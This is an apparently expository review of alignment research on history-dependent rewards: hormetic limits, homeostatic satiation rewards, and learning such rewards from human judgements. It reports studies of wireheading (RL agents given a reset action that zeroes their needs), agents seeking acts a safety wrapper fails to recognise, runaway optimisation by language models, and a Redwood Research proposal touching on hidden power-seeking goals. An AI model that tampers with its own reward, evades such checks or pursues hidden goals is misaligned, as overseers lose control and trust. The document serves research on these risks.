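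The limit is also sensitive to those settings. Changing M by 10%, from 12.4 to 11.2 or 13.6, moves it by about 20%. Henry and colleagues say that little research has measured how fast emotional responses fade, and recommend *ecological momentary assessment*, which asks people about their mood repeatedly during daily life. Henry's doctoral thesis, *The Opponent Process Model of Problematic Pornography Use* (2024), includes a study of this kind with 22 participants. The study concerns a single human behaviour, so it can't supply settings for the actions an AI agent might take.

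Harm in the model levels off, which is a more serious problem for the paperclip scenario. Since a can't exceed 1 and b can't exceed 3, H can't settle below −2. With M = 12.4, a rate of one clip a minute already gives −1.99, and a million clips a minute gives −2. A modest oversupply of paperclips therefore scores almost as badly as the destruction of the world. An agent that follows the limit strictly would stop long before either. But if the agent weighs H against other rewards, any gain worth more than 2 could justify unlimited production.

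Some settings don't produce a usable limit. If the maximum of b were 0.9 instead of 3, H would stay positive however fast the agent worked. The authors want to exclude such settings from the value space. They also warn of settings with a false limit, where the total turns negative at a low rate but positive again at a very high one. In their example, the maximum of b is 1 and M is 4. The steady-state formula gives a negative H at every rate for these values, so the return to positive totals probably comes from the start of the simulation, when a has risen and b hasn't yet caught up.

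The total isn't discounted, so a delayed negative effect keeps its full weight unless the simulation stops too soon. With M = 9.2, a simulation that stopped one hour after a single clip would count nearly 90% of the pleasant effect but only about 10% of the unpleasant one. The code simulates 4,000 minutes, which is long enough for a single clip but might be far too short for a behaviour whose negative effects take months to appear.

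Henry and colleagues also discuss how an agent or a person might exploit the reward. An agent could stimulate people's brains directly to produce pleasure, or a person could reverse the sign of the model, as researchers once did with a drug-discovery model that then designed toxins. They call for better security and for research into what causes human emotions, but do not run tampering experiments.

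They suggest that if some feelings can't be measured on the same scale, each should have its own equation and the agent should obey the lowest limit. They also warn that an agent that notices its limits might start to favour short-term outcomes, and they advise designers to build in a priority for long-term welfare. Designers would then have to supply much of what the method is supposed to provide.

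The limitations they list include the constant rate in the frequency analysis, the computation needed for many combinations of settings, and sensitivity to changes in the environment. The model also assumes that only the a-process causes the b-process, and that pleasure is an acceptable stand-in for human values, which they call an ethical challenge. They propose trying the method on Voyager, an AI agent that plays Minecraft and keeps a library of simple, repeatable skills. This would be a reasonable first test because it would show what an agent does when it reaches a limit but still has other ways to pursue its goal.

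### Substitutes and other agents

A limit on one behaviour doesn't restrict a slightly different one. Suppose an agent makes ten kinds of paper fastener, each at the apex of 0.015 a minute and with its own levels of A and B. With M = 12.4, each kind has an H of 0.109, for a total of +1.09. If people in the office experience all ten as more of the same clutter, the relevant rate is the combined 0.15 a minute, and the formula gives −1.72.

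The result is the same if ten agents each make one kind of clip and none of them counts what the others produce. Henry and colleagues suggest that agents could pool what they learn in a shared database of values. This would give every agent the same settings, but the agents would also need a shared count to know how many clips the office has already received.

Counting everything together isn't a general solution either. A person who is tired of paperclips may still want staples, and a single count for "office supplies" would restrict both. The hormetic alignment paper expects agents to carry out a "multivariate" analysis of several behaviours at once, and it notes that stress can spread between people in a group. It doesn't give equations for how one behaviour should raise the b-process of another, and neither does the rebounding-bandit model.

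Whoever sets the doses also has to make sure that a larger act counts as a larger dose. If making a box of 1,000 clips counts as one dose of 1, the agent can stay under its limit while producing a thousand times as many clips. The definition of a dose can account for size because it includes the strength and duration of an act, but both are constant in the paperclip examples.

These gaps matter more if the limit only filters the agent's actions. The authors say their code could work as a wrapper around almost any machine-learning system, checking outputs without retraining the model. A wrapper doesn't change the agent's goal of making more clips, so the agent still has an incentive to find acts that the wrapper doesn't recognise.

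### A regulator for film recommendations

The closest the group has come to an application is a wrapper for a recommendation system, which Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing echo chamber effects*, call an *allostatic regulator*. (*Allostasis* here means a shift in a person's baseline as b-processes pile up.) It uses only the b-process. Every horror film that a user watches adds to a load, which then fades:

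load at time t = I × sum of e^(−λ(t − tᵢ)) over all horror films watched, where tᵢ is the time of film i

I is the load that one film adds, and λ is the rate at which that load fades. If λ = 0, the load never fades, so the regulator could block a category permanently. If λ is very large, the load vanishes at once and the regulator does nothing. The researchers suggest λ = 0 for illegal hate speech, a very large λ for harmless content, and values in between for everything else.

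They tested the regulator on a simple recommender trained on film ratings. At each step, the recommender listed the 20 films most similar to the last one watched, and a simulated viewer picked one at random. Without regulation, watching a horror film made further horror films more likely. The regulator made horror films count as less similar, and increasingly so as the load grew. In the main simulations, 50 simulated viewers each watched 50 films, one every 72 hours.

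In one setting, each film added a load of I = 0.08, which had a half-life of 100 hours. About 61% of the load remained when the viewer chose the next film, so it was the same kind of tally as in a rebounding bandit with ρ = 0.61. Doubling I and doubling the half-life had similar effects, because either change doubles the total load that a film adds over time. If a viewer watched only horror, the load just before the next film would settle at about 0.25 with the larger I and about 0.28 with the longer half-life.

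The simulated viewers watched fewer horror films with the regulator, and stronger settings reduced the share further. At high settings, horror recommendations stopped for periods but resumed once the load had faded. Henry and colleagues see this as an advantage over a ban, because users keep some access to what they like. They also simulated a version with an a-process, which would allow a short burst, such as an hour of videos on one subject, before recommending a break.

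These results show that the wrapper works as programmed, but not that it improves anyone's wellbeing, because the simulated viewers had no moods and their taste for horror didn't change with what they watched. The study also measured the share of a single genre, which is a weak test of whether the regulator breaks up echo chambers. The authors list the single genre as a limitation and say that mixed-genre films would be a major difficulty in practice. They call for user studies and tests on live platforms, but recognise that companies that earn money from engagement may not want to adopt the regulator.

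## Does a reward that can be satisfied stop an agent from overdoing things?

Hormetic alignment requires someone to work out how much of each behaviour is too much. A *homeostatic reward* is based on a need instead. The agent receives reward for bringing the need closer to a target level, the *set point*, and receives no more once the need reaches that level. This seems to suit an agent that should do enough of something and then stop.

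### Reward as a drop in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed this kind of reward as a theory of how animals learn. An animal's internal state consists of variables such as blood sugar and body temperature, each with its own set point. The *drive*, D, measures how far the variables are from their set points, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

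D = (sum over all variables of |set point − current level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = D before − D after

The constants n and m shape the curve. If n > m > 1, food is worth more to a hungrier animal and each further portion is worth less than the last. Thirst also lowers the value of food.

With one variable and n = 2m, the drive grows with the square of the distance from the set point. This matches the pizza eater's values exactly, which the satiation tally could only approximate. Suppose the eater sits down 3.83 slices short of their set point, and their drive is 1.5 times the square of the shortfall:

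| Slice | Shortfall before | Shortfall after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.83 | 2.83 | 22.04 | 12.04 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 1.83 | 12.04 | 5.04 | 7 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.83 | 5.04 | 1.04 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.83 | −0.17 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 5 | −0.17 | −1.17 | 0.04 | 2.04 | −2 |

The fifth slice overshoots the set point, so its reward is negative. A sixth would be worth −5 and a seventh −8, whereas harm in the hormetic model levels off.

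In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent began 30 units from its set point without knowing which actions would help. In a million trials, it never moved more than 40 units from the set point. But each action changed its internal state by only one unit, so the agent received small penalties long before it could reach a dangerous level. An AI agent that can order a thousand pizzas in a single action doesn't have this protection.

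The theory also needs an extra rule for how a need returns after it has been satisfied. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), a later extension, points out that the internal state in the original framework stays fixed while the agent is inactive. An eater in that framework would not get hungry again between meals.

### Why the result depends on discounting

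If the agent doesn't discount, most of the drives cancel when it adds up its rewards:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D(T−1) − D(T)) = D₀ − D(T)

Only the first and last drives affect the total reward. Suppose the pizza eater's hunger grows by one slice every four hours. Whether they eat four slices at 8:00 or one every four hours, they are 2.83 slices short at 20:00, after the last spaced slice, so both schedules total 22.04 − 12.04 = 10. On the spaced schedule, the eater gains 10 four times and loses 10 three times as the hunger returns. The reward for each slice is correct, but the two schedules still tie, as they do under a reward model that ignores timing.

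Discounting breaks the tie. With a discount factor γ below 1, and no fixed end, the return is

D₀ − (1 − γ) · (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent therefore maximizes its return by minimizing the discounted sum of its drives. Keramati and Gutkin prove this equivalence for γ < 1, and conclude that an animal has to discount rewards to keep its body stable.

They compare it to an hour's walk between two points on a hill, where height represents drive. A walker who wants to spend the hour as low as possible should go straight down, stay at the bottom and climb to the second point at the end. If the walker counts only metres descended minus metres climbed, every route between the two points gives the same total.

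The conclusion depends on defining reward as a change in drive. If a designer instead penalized the agent for its current level of drive at every step of a fixed period, the agent would have a reason to keep its needs low even with γ = 1.

Discounting also makes eating all four slices at 8:00 the better plan, which the eater might not want, because the eater then has a smaller shortfall for most of the day. The eater gave breakfast a total of 22 and the spaced slices 40, counting the enjoyment of each slice and ignoring the hunger in between. A designer could reproduce those totals by rewarding drops in drive without penalising rises, but the agent could then earn more by making people hungry and then feeding them.

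### The safety case for bounded goals

An agent that maximises paperclips always gains from making one more. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argues that bounded goals lower the stakes and so reduce the incentive for extreme actions. For example, too much food is bad for the goal of being well fed, even when it doesn't affect other goals. Having several such goals also helps, because extra food can't make up for a lack of water.

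A reward that can be satisfied gives an agent less reason to overdo things, but the agent can still gain by making success more likely. If it has a 99% chance of keeping a need within range, it might go to great lengths to reach 99.9%. A set point also doesn't restrict how the agent reaches it.

Pihlakas built a set of benchmarks to test whether agents can handle such goals. (Joel Pyykkö co-authored the first four versions.) An agent moves around a grid with 25 open squares, looking for food and, in some tasks, water or coins. In the simplest task, more food is always better. In the homeostatic tasks, the agent loses points when its food or water level is too low or too high.

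The table shows average scores on maps that changed between episodes. DQN and PPO are standard learning algorithms, and the ranges cover three neural network designs.

| Task | Random moves | DQN | PPO | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much food as possible | 0.85 | 19.9 | 4.5 to 9.5 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food within a range | −90.75 | −91.6 to −90.7 | about −92.3 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
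| Food and water within a range | −181.76 | −184.4 to −182.1 | about −184.6 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

DQN and GPT-4o mini did as well as the handwritten rules when more food was always better. When they had to stay within a range, they did about as badly as an agent moving at random, although simple rules could get a positive score. The learning algorithms had about a million steps of training in each of 100 trials, while GPT-4o mini had only one trial per task.

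These results don't show that the agents ate too much. GPT-4o mini lost 92.75 points with one need and exactly twice as many with two. A third algorithm, A2C, got the same two scores with two of its networks on a fixed map. These scores are consistent with agents that neither ate nor drank.

### Language models with two needs

Later tests did not use a map. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini to keep a number near a target for 100 steps. At each step the number changed at random by between −5 and +3, and the model chose how much to add. Since the average change was −1, adding about 1 per step would keep the number steady.

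The models saw a reward of 1 for each unit they added. When the number was more than 10 away from the target, they also saw a penalty of 10 times the distance. At 20 units above the target, for instance, the penalty was 200 per step, far more than the reward for adding a few units. Each model played ten episodes of each task.

*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that both models largely succeeded at keeping one number on target. With two independent numbers, both models often pushed one of them far above its target. One model added more at each step than at the step before. Sometimes a model stopped correcting one of the numbers and let it drift.

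In another task, the models had up to 10 units per step to divide between two goals with diminishing returns. Both models often put everything into one goal. A hint about balance helped a lot but didn't eliminate the problem.

The failures often began after tens of successful steps, when the models' context windows were still far from full. Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that the models may have started to copy their own recent actions instead of responding to the numbers, but they did not test this explanation.

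DQN and PPO were trained on the rewards in the grid tasks, but these models were only given them as text. The experiment therefore tests whether a model follows a bounded goal described to it, not what a homeostatic reward would do in training. Both models also date from 2024 and are much weaker than those of late 2026.

### An agent that can reset its own needs

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents on a homeostatic reward in two small grid tasks and tested whether limiting the total reward protects it from misuse. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Success at step t out of T gives a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T, so faster solutions get more.

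The agent also has three needs: seeing new views, grasping objects and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step, up to 1. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking up an object or opening a door reduces that need to 0. The drive is the sum of the three squared needs, and the agent receives any drop in the drive as a reward in addition to the task reward. The agent observes its current needs but not which views it has already seen, so the reward still depends partly on history.

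In some runs, Metoyer gave the agent an action that set all three needs to zero without doing anything for the task. Researchers call this kind of tampering with one's own reward *wireheading*.

The agent can't gain much reward by cheating. The drive starts at 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.75. The undiscounted satiation rewards add up to the first drive minus the last, and a drive can't be negative, so their total can't exceed 0.75. Discounting can only lower this limit, as the return formula above shows. The limit still holds with the reset, which only makes the next drive zero. If the agent presses at once, it gets a reward of 0.75, and a second press straight afterwards gives it nothing.

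An agent that never finishes the task therefore earns at most 0.75 per episode. An agent that presses once and then walks to the goal can earn about twice that. In DoorKey, the shortest route had a median length of 17 steps, which gives a discounted task reward of about 0.82 and a total of about 1.57. Metoyer calculated the returns for 200 layouts of each task. For every growth rate he used to train agents with the reset, the best solution he checked had a return of at least 1.46 on every layout.

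He trained 20 agents for each setting with PPO, for two million steps each. He counted the task as solved if an agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes late in training. "Normalisation" in the table is a common technique that rescales the learning signals in each batch of experience to a standard size.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with reset | Solved without reset |
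|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| **DoorKey, total** | | | **2 of 80** | **71 of 80** |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey with normalisation, the satiation reward helped only when the agent could not reset it. Agents trained on the task reward alone solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding satiation with the slower growth rate raised this to all 20, but also adding the reset lowered it to 1.

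Metoyer then penalised the agents for each press, again in DoorKey with normalisation and the slower growth rate. With a penalty of 0.01, 3 of 20 agents solved the task. All 20 solved it with a penalty of 0.1 or 1, although at 0.1 they learned more slowly than agents without a reset. Designers can only penalise tampering that they can detect, and if they can detect it reliably, they may be able to block it altogether.

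Starting with the third of five rounds of experiments, Metoyer recorded his predictions and scoring rules in a locked file before training. The lock times are self-reported. The results supported 14 of the 23 hypotheses. One that failed was that a penalty of 0.1 per press would leave only 3 of 20 agents solving the task. He calculated the returns for the 200 layouts after the experiments, so those were not predictions.

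### A failure of learning

The reward already favoured solving the task over cheating, so the obvious fix of changing the reward to make cheating less attractive does not apply. When Metoyer tested the trained DoorKey agents with the reset, their average returns were 0.69 to 0.72, less than half of what a solution would have earned. They collected 93–96% of the maximum satiation reward and almost none of the task reward.

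The agents didn't press the reset obsessively either. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press it 14% of the time. The trained agents pressed it 6–10% of the time when needs grew slowly and 19–27% when they grew quickly. Overall, their behaviour was close to random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Metoyer considers it safer to say that the algorithm failed to learn the task than that it learned to tamper.

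His explanation, which he hasn't tested, is that random behaviour already keeps the needs low when a reset is available. If the agent presses the reset about once every seven steps, each need grows to only about 7/160 = 0.04 at the slower rate. Picking up the key then lowers the drive by about 0.002, compared with at least 0.25 at the start of an episode, so the satiation reward no longer guides the agent toward keys and doors.

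Losing these hints can't be the whole explanation, because agents with only the task reward had no hints and still solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Metoyer suggests that the frequent small rewards for pressing also drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. Of the 80 DoorKey agents with a reset, 79 reached the goal at least once, typically early in training. But 77 of those 79 still failed, and only 7 of the 77 had partly learned the task before getting worse.

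Some agents without a reset overdid things. In DoorKey with normalisation, they kept dropping the key and picking it up again to relieve the need to grasp. At the end of training, none of 20 agents were still doing this when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 were at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. This was a bad strategy even by the agents' own reward. At a growth rate of 1/20, it kept the need to grasp low while the other two needs stayed near their maximum, and the average return was −0.94. Agents in KeyCorridor also repeated pick-ups early in training, but almost all stopped.

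The best evidence for satiation comes from a comparison with an unlimited reward. With normalisation off, Metoyer gave 20 DoorKey agents a fixed bonus for every pick-up, and all of them kept repeating the pick-up, about 297 times per episode. None of the 100 agents trained with satiation, also with normalisation off, did so. A reward that runs out can therefore prevent some repetition, but the result depended on a detail of the training algorithm.

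Recovery itself didn't help the agents learn, although Metoyer had expected growing needs to create urgency and speed up learning. Agents whose needs grew by 1/160 per step took a median of 312,000 steps to solve DoorKey for the first time, compared with 283,000 for agents whose needs never grew.

Small grid tasks are useful here because a researcher can calculate what the best behaviour would earn and compare it with what agents learn. The experiments refute the claim that a limit on reward is sufficient protection, but they can't show how often larger systems would fail in the same way. Metoyer used one learning algorithm with nearly the same settings throughout, including a setting that encourages random behaviour, and made the reset available at every step. He mentions that a similar problem could arise in training language models, but has no evidence about it.

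### Satisfying the wants of a trained model

The rewards discussed so far influence what an agent learns, but a separate proposal concerns models that have finished training and may have acquired unintended wants. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends that developers satisfy such wants when this takes few resources, as long as they don't catch the model behaving dangerously. For example, if a model wants a high score from a grader, the developers could promise it a high score on every task, plus a small bonus for good work.

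The reasoning is similar to the case for making sure people have enough to eat. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to get food, but well-fed people don't have that motive. A model whose reward is already satisfied has less to gain from working against its developers. It may also work more honestly on problems where people can't easily check the results, since it no longer needs to pursue a high score.

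Metoyer's results don't count directly against this idea. His agents failed because the satiation reward interfered with their learning, whereas developers could give a trained model its promised reward without changing the version people use. Redwood Research acknowledges that a satisfied model might try less hard, but thinks developers can test for this.

The main drawback is that satisfying a harmless want could give a more dangerous one more influence. Suppose 90% of a model's motivation is a wish for high scores and 10% is a wish for power. Once it has high scores, the wish for power could determine most of what it does, although it would still have a reason to avoid getting caught. Developers would therefore need to be fairly confident that the model has no ambitious hidden goals, which is harder to establish than whether it likes high scores. Redwood Research thinks the approach is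 most promising for models that mostly want to help and can't yet overpower their developers. It doesn't expect the approach to be enough for models vastly more powerful than people.

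## How can a history-dependent reward be learned from human judgements?

Instead of writing down how value falls and recovers, a designer can try to learn it from people's judgements. Most methods start from Christiano and colleagues' comparison model. If the scores R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the rewards r̂ over the two clips, the formula given earlier simplifies to

P(judge prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

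so the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts r̂ to lower the *cross-entropy loss*, as *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) sets out. For each comparison, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice. A choice that the model considered 73% likely costs 0.31, and one that it considered 27% likely costs 1.31.

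If the clips are equally long, adding 5 to the reward of every step does not change the model's predictions. The model can therefore learn from comparisons that a fifth slice of pizza is worse than a fourth, but it can learn that the fifth is worse than nothing only if some clips show the eater having nothing. Setting a hormetic limit requires knowing where zero is on the reward scale.

### A judge who tires of pizza

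Suppose a judge watches clips that each show two meals, and values the meals as the pizza eater does. A first slice is worth 10, a second slice 7, and a salad always 8.

| Clip | Value to the judge |
|---|---|
| Slice, slice | 17 |
| Slice, salad | 18 |
| Salad, slice | 18 |
| Salad, salad | 16 |

By the formula, the judge picks "slice, salad" over "slice, slice" 73% of the time, and "salad, slice" over "salad, salad" 88% of the time. The clips in each pair differ only in their second meal, so if r̂ depends only on the current meal, its predictions for both pairs depend on the same number, the reward for a slice minus the reward for a salad. To match these percentages, that number would have to be −1 for the first pair and +2 for the second.

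The learned reward is a compromise that depends on how common each comparison is in the data. If the two pairs are equally common, the best fit is about +0.30, and an agent trained on this reward serves only slices. If the first pair makes up 80% of the data, the best fit is about −0.44, and the agent serves only salads. The agent never learns to serve one of each, which the judge likes best.

Discounting doesn't help. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses a discounted sum for each clip, but discounting would multiply the second meal's reward by the same γ whatever the first meal was, so the two pairs would still require opposite signs.

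### Learning a memory from ratings of whole runs

Early and colleagues deal with this by adding the hidden state h described earlier, which builds up as the judge watches. They use a *long short-term memory* network (LSTM) to learn the reward and the rule for updating h together. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers forward as its memory. In their best version, the part that predicts the reward receives both the memory and the current step, so the memory only has to store what matters about the past.

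Their training data consists of ratings rather than comparisons. Each rating is the total score of a whole run, and the network learns rewards for each step that add up as closely as possible to that total. Four of the five tasks are treasure hunts of 100 steps. One is the key task described earlier, and in the others the reward depends on the time or on how long the agent has spent in a charging zone. In the fifth task, a spacecraft must spend 50 steps on a landing pad, take off again and hover. The team used 5,000 labelled runs for each treasure task and 9,762 for the lander.

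In the key task, a Markov network's predictions of the total had a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the best LSTM version. Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards and added the LSTM's memory to what the agents observed. With the best version, the agents came close to those that had the true reward and the true hidden state, and in two tasks they did better. Agents with the true reward but no access to the hidden state did poorly. (For the lander, the team evaluated only the better half of its reward models, because most of the others had got stuck during training.)

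The memory is fairly easy to inspect because the researchers limited it to two numbers, which they could plot. In the key task, the points for "key" and "no key" form separate groups. The researchers also ran hand-written paths through the network to check that the memory changed at the right moments. However, they knew in advance that two numbers would be enough and what those numbers should represent, neither of which is known for a human judge.

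Early and colleagues generated all the labels with a program and imitated human error by swapping some of them between runs. In almost every test, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the best LSTM version did as badly as the Markov network trained on correct labels. But people's errors may follow a pattern. Early and colleagues also acknowledge that people find it easier to compare runs than to give each one a number.

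The experiments also don't test recovery from habituation, because none of the five tasks has a memory that fades when an event stops. The charge, for example, only ever rises. The method itself assumes that the hidden state never affects what happens next in the environment. This holds for a judge who only watches, but not for someone whose state changes what they do, such as an eater who gets full and leaves the table.

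### Scoring each step from its history

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, kept the comparisons and changed how the model scores a clip:

R = sum over t of w(t) · r̂(t)

Here r̂(t) depends on every step of the clip up to t, so a second slice can get a lower reward than the first. The weight w(t) represents how much step t counts in the judgement. It depends on the whole clip, including later steps, and the weights add up to 1. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, computes both the rewards and the weights. It can use any earlier step directly, whereas an LSTM has access to earlier steps only through its running memory.

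The researchers themselves compared pairs of three-second clips. They made 100 to 1,000 comparisons per dataset, which usually took ten minutes or less and otherwise took one to two hours. They then trained agents on the learned rewards, using stored data from three kinds of simulated task. The table shows scores averaged over eight runs, and higher scores are better. The "task reward" column is for agents trained on the benchmark's own reward.

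| Tasks | Task reward | Markov model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

These gains don't show that the human judgements depended on history. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a program as the judge. The program added up Markov rewards and always chose the higher total, so there was no history effect to learn. The Preference Transformer still beat the Markov model in the maze by 50.0 to 26.3. The team's explanation is that a model using the history can produce a reward that is easier for an agent to learn from.

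The hopping and walking tasks are more suggestive, because the Preference Transformer beat the Markov model there by 21 points when humans judged but by only 0.5 when the program did (80.1 against 79.6). But most of the 21 points come from one of the four datasets, where the Markov model averaged 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30.3.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a double backflip in each jump from 300 comparisons, which is better evidence that the model can use history. An agent with a Markov reward failed to learn this. The reward has to reflect how many times the robot has already turned over, which its current position doesn't show. Modelling habituation would also require counting repetitions, but the reward would fall with repetition, whereas the judges here wanted the second flip.

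Researchers can plot the predicted reward r̂ and the weight w over a clip. In the maze, the weight rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. These plots show when the model responds to something, but not what information it has kept from earlier steps, which it stores in 256 numbers per step.

The weights also make r̂ harder to interpret. Two slices in a row get a score of 8.5 if their rewards are 10 and 7 and they count equally, but also if their rewards are 10 and 5.5 and the first counts twice as much. Kim and colleagues train the agent on r̂ alone, without the weights, so the agent could receive either 7 or 5.5 for the second slice.

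Their agents also saw only the current state in the main experiments, although the reward depended on earlier steps. When the team added the previous step's predicted reward to the state, the maze score fell from 49.4 to 37.8. They suspect that the learning algorithm's settings suited only ordinary states. A single number also summarizes up to 100 earlier steps poorly, so the result is weak evidence against adding history to the state.

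### Learning a reward machine by asking questions

The memory of a reward machine is easier to inspect because it is a finite diagram of internal states. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, can learn such a diagram from answers to questions.

L* keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each possible continuation, and queries the output for each combination. It treats histories with identical rows as one internal state. The algorithm then proposes a machine and requests a counterexample, a sequence for which the machine is wrong. It adds the counterexample to the table and repeats until there are none left.

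In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020) used L* to learn *Mealy machines*, which produce an output, here a reward, with every transition. In one task, an agent earns 10 for getting a treasure map, 70 for then hiring a guide, 95 for reaching the treasure and 180 for selling it to a jeweller. If it goes straight from the map to the jeweller, it earns nothing there.

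To answer each question, the agent has to act out the sequence in the environment and record its rewards. This took an average of 835 questions for the treasure hunt, 850 for a small grid puzzle and 6,060 for an office delivery task. The agents earned much more than a deep learning agent that was given counts of its earlier observations but not their order. Rens and colleagues chose this baseline because a purely Markov agent would not have been a fair comparison. The learned machine for the office was smaller than the one the researchers had written, because L* always finds the smallest machine that behaves the same way.

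The method requires a known model of how the environment responds to actions, and the agent must be able to reset everything to the start at any time. The second requirement is a serious problem for habituation, because a person who has eaten four slices to answer one question can't immediately become hungry again to answer the next.

*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) replaces the numerical answers with comparisons. Its algorithm, REMAP, fills the table with unknowns. If the teacher calls two sequences equally good, REMAP merges their unknowns. Otherwise, it records which unknown is larger. A solver then picks values from a known list of possible rewards to fit all the answers. The teacher still has to provide some numbers, because each counterexample comes with its correct reward.

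People compare the reward at the end of each sequence, not the total. In the pizza example, they might be asked whether a slice is worth more after a salad or after another slice. Their answer is directly about the effect of repetition, whereas someone choosing between clips judges everything in them together.

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 tasks in two grid worlds, with a program as the teacher. When the teacher could check a proposed machine exactly, REMAP always found the right one. When the teacher checked only a random sample of sequences, mistakes became rarer as the sample grew. REMAP used about 0.21 · N · ln N comparisons for N sequences in the table, or about 1,460 for 1,000 sequences. The tests measured whether REMAP recovered the true machine and didn't include a Markov baseline.

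The simulated teacher never contradicted itself, and Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent answers to future work. The standard comparison model handles inconsistency better because it predicts probabilities, so it can attribute an odd answer to chance. REMAP also depends on exact ties to merge histories, and such ties would be rare if satiation fades gradually.

When the learner can't ask the person questions, it can use comparisons that have already been collected. In *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rahmani and Fu (2025) learn an automaton from a fixed set of comparisons, including pairs that the person can't rank. The automaton sorts whole sequences into ranks and doesn't give a reward for each step. Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether an automaton of a given size fits the comparisons is NP-complete, so no known method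 is fast in every case. Their algorithm finds the right automaton if the comparisons cover certain key cases.

### Has anyone tested habituation?

Researchers increasingly accept that preferences can depend on history. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes a shift towards reward models that read whole sequences, and it combines several of them because labels from different sources may follow different criteria. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) collects judges' reasons for their choices but still simply adds up a reward for each step. Its training also penalises rewards that vary a lot over time, which could flatten a sharp drop in value after a repetition.

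Other recent work learns reward machines without human judgements. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) and *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infer them from an agent's behaviour. In *RLAF* (2025), an automaton supplies the comparisons instead of a human judge.

None of this work tests habituation directly. A test would have to check both that the learned reward falls with repetition and that it recovers after a break, and no published study of learning from preferences appears to have done this.

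### What a short clip can't show

Recovery is harder to learn than satiation. At the recovery rate of the median golfer in Hartmann's study, only about 0.0003% of the satiation would fade during a three-second clip. A model in which golf never regained its value would therefore predict judgements of such clips just as well as one in which it recovers in a month.

The models' memory is also limited by design. The Preference Transformer uses at most the last 100 steps, and Early and colleagues' model resets its memory to the same starting value before each run, so neither could account for a round of golf played the day before.

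To learn slow recovery, a developer would need dated judgements from the same person on different days. Similarly, Early and colleagues propose training a household robot on its owner's periodic satisfaction ratings. It would be easier to tell a judge that the golfer last played three weeks ago, but the judge would then be guessing how the golfer feels.

Even a clear effect of history may come from the judge's memory rather than the value of the outcome. Suppose one judge thinks every slice is worth 10 but, by the second slice, has forgotten half of what the first was worth, and so rates the two at 5 + 10 = 15. Another judge remembers everything but finds the second slice half as good, and rates them at 10 + 5 = 15. The second slice is worth 10 to the first judge and 5 to the second, so an agent that could serve a salad worth 8 instead should do so only for the second judge.

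Early and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same whether the hidden state is in the judge's mind or in the world. They note that people's ratings of an experience tend to depend heavily on its best moment and its end. Judges may also give the end of a clip extra weight because they imagine what comes next, and *SP3O* models this possibility. Showing the two judges in the example the same two meals in both orders would distinguish them, because only the forgetful judge cares which meal comes last.

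## How can tests separate discounting from habituation?

Suppose someone will receive the same outcome at three steps in a row, and values the three in advance at 1, 0.8 and 0.64. These values could come from a discount factor of 0.8 with no habituation, or from habituation that removes a fifth of the remaining value with each repetition, with no discounting. Both explanations fit perfectly, so asking more people the same question wouldn't help tell them apart.

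Delaying the third outcome separates discounting from habituation. If it comes at step 5 instead of step 2, a discount factor of 0.8 cuts its value from 0.64 to 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If the person habituates but doesn't discount, the value rises to 1 when the habituation has time to wear off, and stays at 0.64 if it never does.

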